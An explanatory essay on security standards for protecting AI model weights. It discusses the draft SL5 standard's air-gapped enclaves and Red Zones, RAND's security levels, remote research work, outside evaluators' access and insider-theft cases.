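### A closed network with enclaves inside it

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turn RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. They published version 0.1, a preliminary draft, in March for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project. Everything in it is a proposal, even the sentences with "must". This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, so it leaves out many everyday rules for staff laptops.

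It assumes that an attacking operation might have the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for AI companies close to automating their own research, whose models would be an obvious target for other governments.

The central idea is an "air-gapped" network, one with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated areas for the models that the company has decided need SL5 protection and for the systems that need direct access to them. The company trains, runs and fine-tunes these models inside the enclaves, and also does mechanistic interpretability there, the study of how a model works internally. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility.

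Thiergart and colleagues are especially strict about code in the enclaves: "Interactive coding environments are prohibited within Weight Enclaves". Researchers often type a command, look at the result and adjust the next one. In an enclave, the company would first have to test each program and sign it cryptographically, so that the machines accept only approved code. Suppose a researcher wants to try 20 small changes to a model in an afternoon, and each approval takes an hour. The approvals would take 20 hours, unless she could plan all the changes in advance and put them in one program.

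A researcher has more freedom on the wider network outside the enclaves. It supports "rapid prototyping and experimentation", including with code that has not had a full human review, provided that experiments run in confined environments. From this network, she can send questions to a protected model through a controlled interface and then analyse the answers outside the enclaves. Less risky models can run entirely outside the enclaves.

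A physical limit on outgoing data is the last defence for the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen a figure for this limit. They suggest reducing legitimate traffic by combining results inside the enclave or removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

They also acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than its normal output. At 50 gigabytes a year, the 1-terabyte model would take 20 years to copy out, a 14-gigabyte test model about 102 days, and 2 megabytes of training code about 21 minutes. Code and other algorithmic insights therefore need different protection, which in this design comes mainly from the air gap around the whole network.

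### Remote offices, but not ordinary homes

The draft allows some remote work, since the secure network can include "remote office locations (such as in San Francisco)" far from the data centre with the weights. These offices have to meet the same requirements as every other site. Any machine that can reach protected information over the network has to be in what Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone.

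A Red Zone is a room or building built to standards based on those for US intelligence facilities. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with soundproofing and shielding against radio signals. It can't have windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Connections between sites pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers.

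Thiergart and colleagues exclude homes implicitly, without mentioning them. In theory someone could build a Red Zone in a house, but no ordinary study or spare bedroom would qualify. A remote desktop wouldn't solve the problem either, because even if the files stayed on the company's servers, the laptop displaying them would itself be a system with access to the network. The draft is stricter in this respect than the arrangement that let some US defence staff reach classified networks from home in 2020.

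Working in a remote office would also be inconvenient. All equipment has to use cables, and the ban on collaborative devices covers cameras, microphones and video conferencing. A researcher in San Francisco could exchange files with a colleague at another secure site but could not video call him from her desk.

The rules on escorts look harder still to apply to a research team. The draft gives each job one of five sensitivity levels, with the highest for custodians of the weights. Only people at that level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. If 300 researchers used the secure network every day and 30 of them had the highest clearance, each of the 30 would have to escort nine colleagues on average. The company could give nearly everyone the highest clearance, but then the levels would do little to separate researchers from custodians. This part of the draft probably needs revision if the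 wider network is to support fast everyday research.

Thiergart and colleagues list several other unresolved problems. They don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between enclaves well enough against state attackers. If nobody can, links to remote offices may be doubtful too. They are also unsure how much assurance a company provides when its own security chief certifies its buildings.

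### What AI companies have taken up

Many of the experts RAND interviewed believed that organisations had already adopted many of its measures, especially those at the lower levels. But current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group expects that, without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they achieve SL5.

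The companies' security staff have been involved in the draft, whose acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the contents. A profile of Thiergart published by MATS, a research training programme, says her team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies. That is a sign of serious interest, but not evidence that researchers at any company already work under these rules.

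### One researcher's week

Suppose a researcher works in the office from Tuesday to Thursday and at home on Monday and Friday. In a typical week she spends two days reviewing colleagues' training code and two days running an experiment through an interface, sending a large model thousands of questions and comparing the answers. She spends one day working directly on the weights, editing some of the numbers to see how the model's behaviour changes.

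The table shows which of these tasks she could do at home. The answers for the first four levels are inferences from RAND's rules on devices, networks and interfaces, because RAND does not organise those levels around home and office.

| Scheme | Code review at home | Experiment through an interface at home | Direct work on weights at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL1 | Yes, on a company device | Yes | Yes, possibly with a local copy |
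| RAND SL2 | Yes | Yes, through a VPN | Yes, through a VPN, with the weights on a server |
| RAND SL3 | Yes, but in a browser for code that can reach the weights | Yes, through an approved interface | Only with limits on output |
| RAND SL4 | Yes, on a stripped-down device if the code is sensitive | Yes, within the hardware limit | No |
| RAND SL5 | Only code kept outside the isolated network | Possibly, if a tamper-proof device serves the model | No |
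| SL5 Standard (draft) | Only code kept outside the secure network | No | No |

At SL3, her week hardly changes. She does her day of direct work in the isolated room and fits her other tasks around it. If she needs only a little output from the weights, she may not need the room.

Under the draft standard, if the training code is on the secure network, all five days of her work have to take place in a Red Zone, but she is in the office for only three. She could spend Monday and Friday on published papers or on code unrelated to the protected models. If she doesn't have two days of such work each week, she has to come in more often or do less research.

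Her office days would also change, because she could submit approved code to the enclave from a Red Zone in another city and would not sit beside the machines that hold the weights. In this scheme, "on site" means at an approved site, which may not be where the model is.

### Which work needs an approved site?

One view is that researchers should have to be on site only when they work directly with weights, because stolen weights are usable at once and the company can't recall them. This would inconvenience only a small group, since relatively few people need unrestricted access. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require someone to read the full weights, and its SL3 benchmark limits the isolated room to 50 people.

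Under this approach, the researcher's code, notes and access keys could still leak from home. Requiring her to be on site to access the weights is worthwhile only if nobody can get the same access remotely with her password.

A graded system would set the rules by how sensitive each item is. A researcher could read ordinary code at home but would have to come in for the most valuable training methods. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights is built around this kind of grading, in which the protection an insight needs depends on which attackers might want it. The report treats compartmentalisation, giving people only the parts they need for their work, as a core principle.

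Grading files by sensitivity lets researchers do more on the days they work from home, but somebody has to classify thousands of files and keep the labels up to date. A vague message sent on Monday may be on six laptops by Thursday, when the idea in it turns out to halve the cost of training.

People object to strict isolation most strongly because of its effect on research. RAND found that its experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply on the higher levels, especially about measures that would reduce productivity, collaboration or the quality of a company's culture. Some experts said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some called extremely useful and others said would seriously harm legitimate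 work without stopping theft.

Isolation could also make hiring harder. Under the draft standard, everyone completes a long background disclosure modelled on the form for US government clearances. People in more sensitive jobs must also report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs and give notice of travel. Those with the highest clearance accept further restrictions after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, which is a serious gap for an industry that recruits internationally. Someone who can't commute to a Red Zone most days, perhaps because of a disability or a sick parent, would also be excluded from much of the work.

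Workarounds are the other concern, since many of the employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed had turned to unofficial methods when security tools blocked their work. Those employees worked at an ordinary company, though, where they could easily move a file to a USB drive. A researcher on an air-gapped network can't email the weights to herself, but she can still remember an idea, write it down at home and discuss it with a colleague on a private phone. The concern is therefore much stronger for algorithmic insights than for weights. A company that isolates everything may protect its weights well but push conversations about its methods onto private phones.

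The SL5 Task Force partly answers the complaint about cost. It aims to let companies switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so they can construct the buildings and order the hardware before requiring anyone to use them. This postpones the loss of flexibility until the risk justifies it. But the aim doesn't specify when the risk is high enough, and a company competing with rivals will be tempted to delay the switch.

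The SL3 arrangement seems the most reasonable of these options for a company that mainly fears criminals and its own employees. It keeps the weights in a few places and still allows most work from home. A private house is much harder to defend against the state attackers in the draft standard.

### Outside evaluators and secure reading rooms

Outside evaluators present a similar problem because they need to see sensitive material but don't work for the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it did this because it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, such as details of its computing resources and training.

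The six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal AI tools have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that the equipment includes laptops issued by Anthropic and that the team's access to internal tools is roughly the same as that of the company's own risk assessors. Neither article mentions whether the evaluators must use that workspace or may take the laptops home.

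Issuing laptops is a sensible choice wherever the evaluators work. Anthropic can manage the machines and take them back when the arrangement ends. If METR's staff used their own computers, their notes could end up on the same machines as files from other companies they evaluate.

A stricter proposal is a secure reading room, controlled by the company, where auditors would read sensitive documents on the company's machines and leave without copies. Britain's SafePods already work much the same way for researchers who use confidential statistics. A reading room would suit someone who needs two weeks with a company's test results and safety plans, but would work less well for an evaluator who has to rerun experiments for months and question the engineers about them.

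Letting an auditor work on weights in such a room would be more controversial. At SL4, RAND calls for a clear policy that third parties never have access to the weights or to the protected set-up around them. Under that policy, an outside auditor could query the model through an interface but could not examine its internal workings directly. A company that wanted a full independent inspection at SL4 would have to make an exception or treat the auditor as its own staff, with the same screening. The draft SL5 standard is more flexible on physical access and lets visitors enter a Red Zone with an escort.

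A company also has to decide what an evaluator may publish, whatever room or laptop she uses. Under the terms for METR's embedded team, Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Сизов lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture among these categories. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

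For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had a broader right to redact, which covered any non-public information. It allowed METR to share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it was protecting insights that a reader could use without copying any files.

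METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. This is better than no disclosure, but readers still have to trust conclusions they can't check. A reading room would have the same drawback, because an auditor who isn't allowed to take documents out might not be able to quote them either.

### Why attendance alone does not prevent copying

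People can take sensitive files home even from a highly secure workplace, as Nghia Pho's case showed. In 2026, US prosecutors accused an OpenAI employee of recording meetings and uploading files. The alleged conduct was deliberate, so it has little bearing on staff who copy a file to finish their work. But if the allegation is true, the employee's authorised access made the copying possible, and more days in the office would not have removed that access.

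Colleagues might notice odd behaviour more easily in person. According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had seen worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. That is a reason to make reporting easy, although the figure doesn't show whether office staff notice more than remote colleagues do. In the other cases, apparently nobody noticed anything, so a company would have had to rely on technical limits or its logs.
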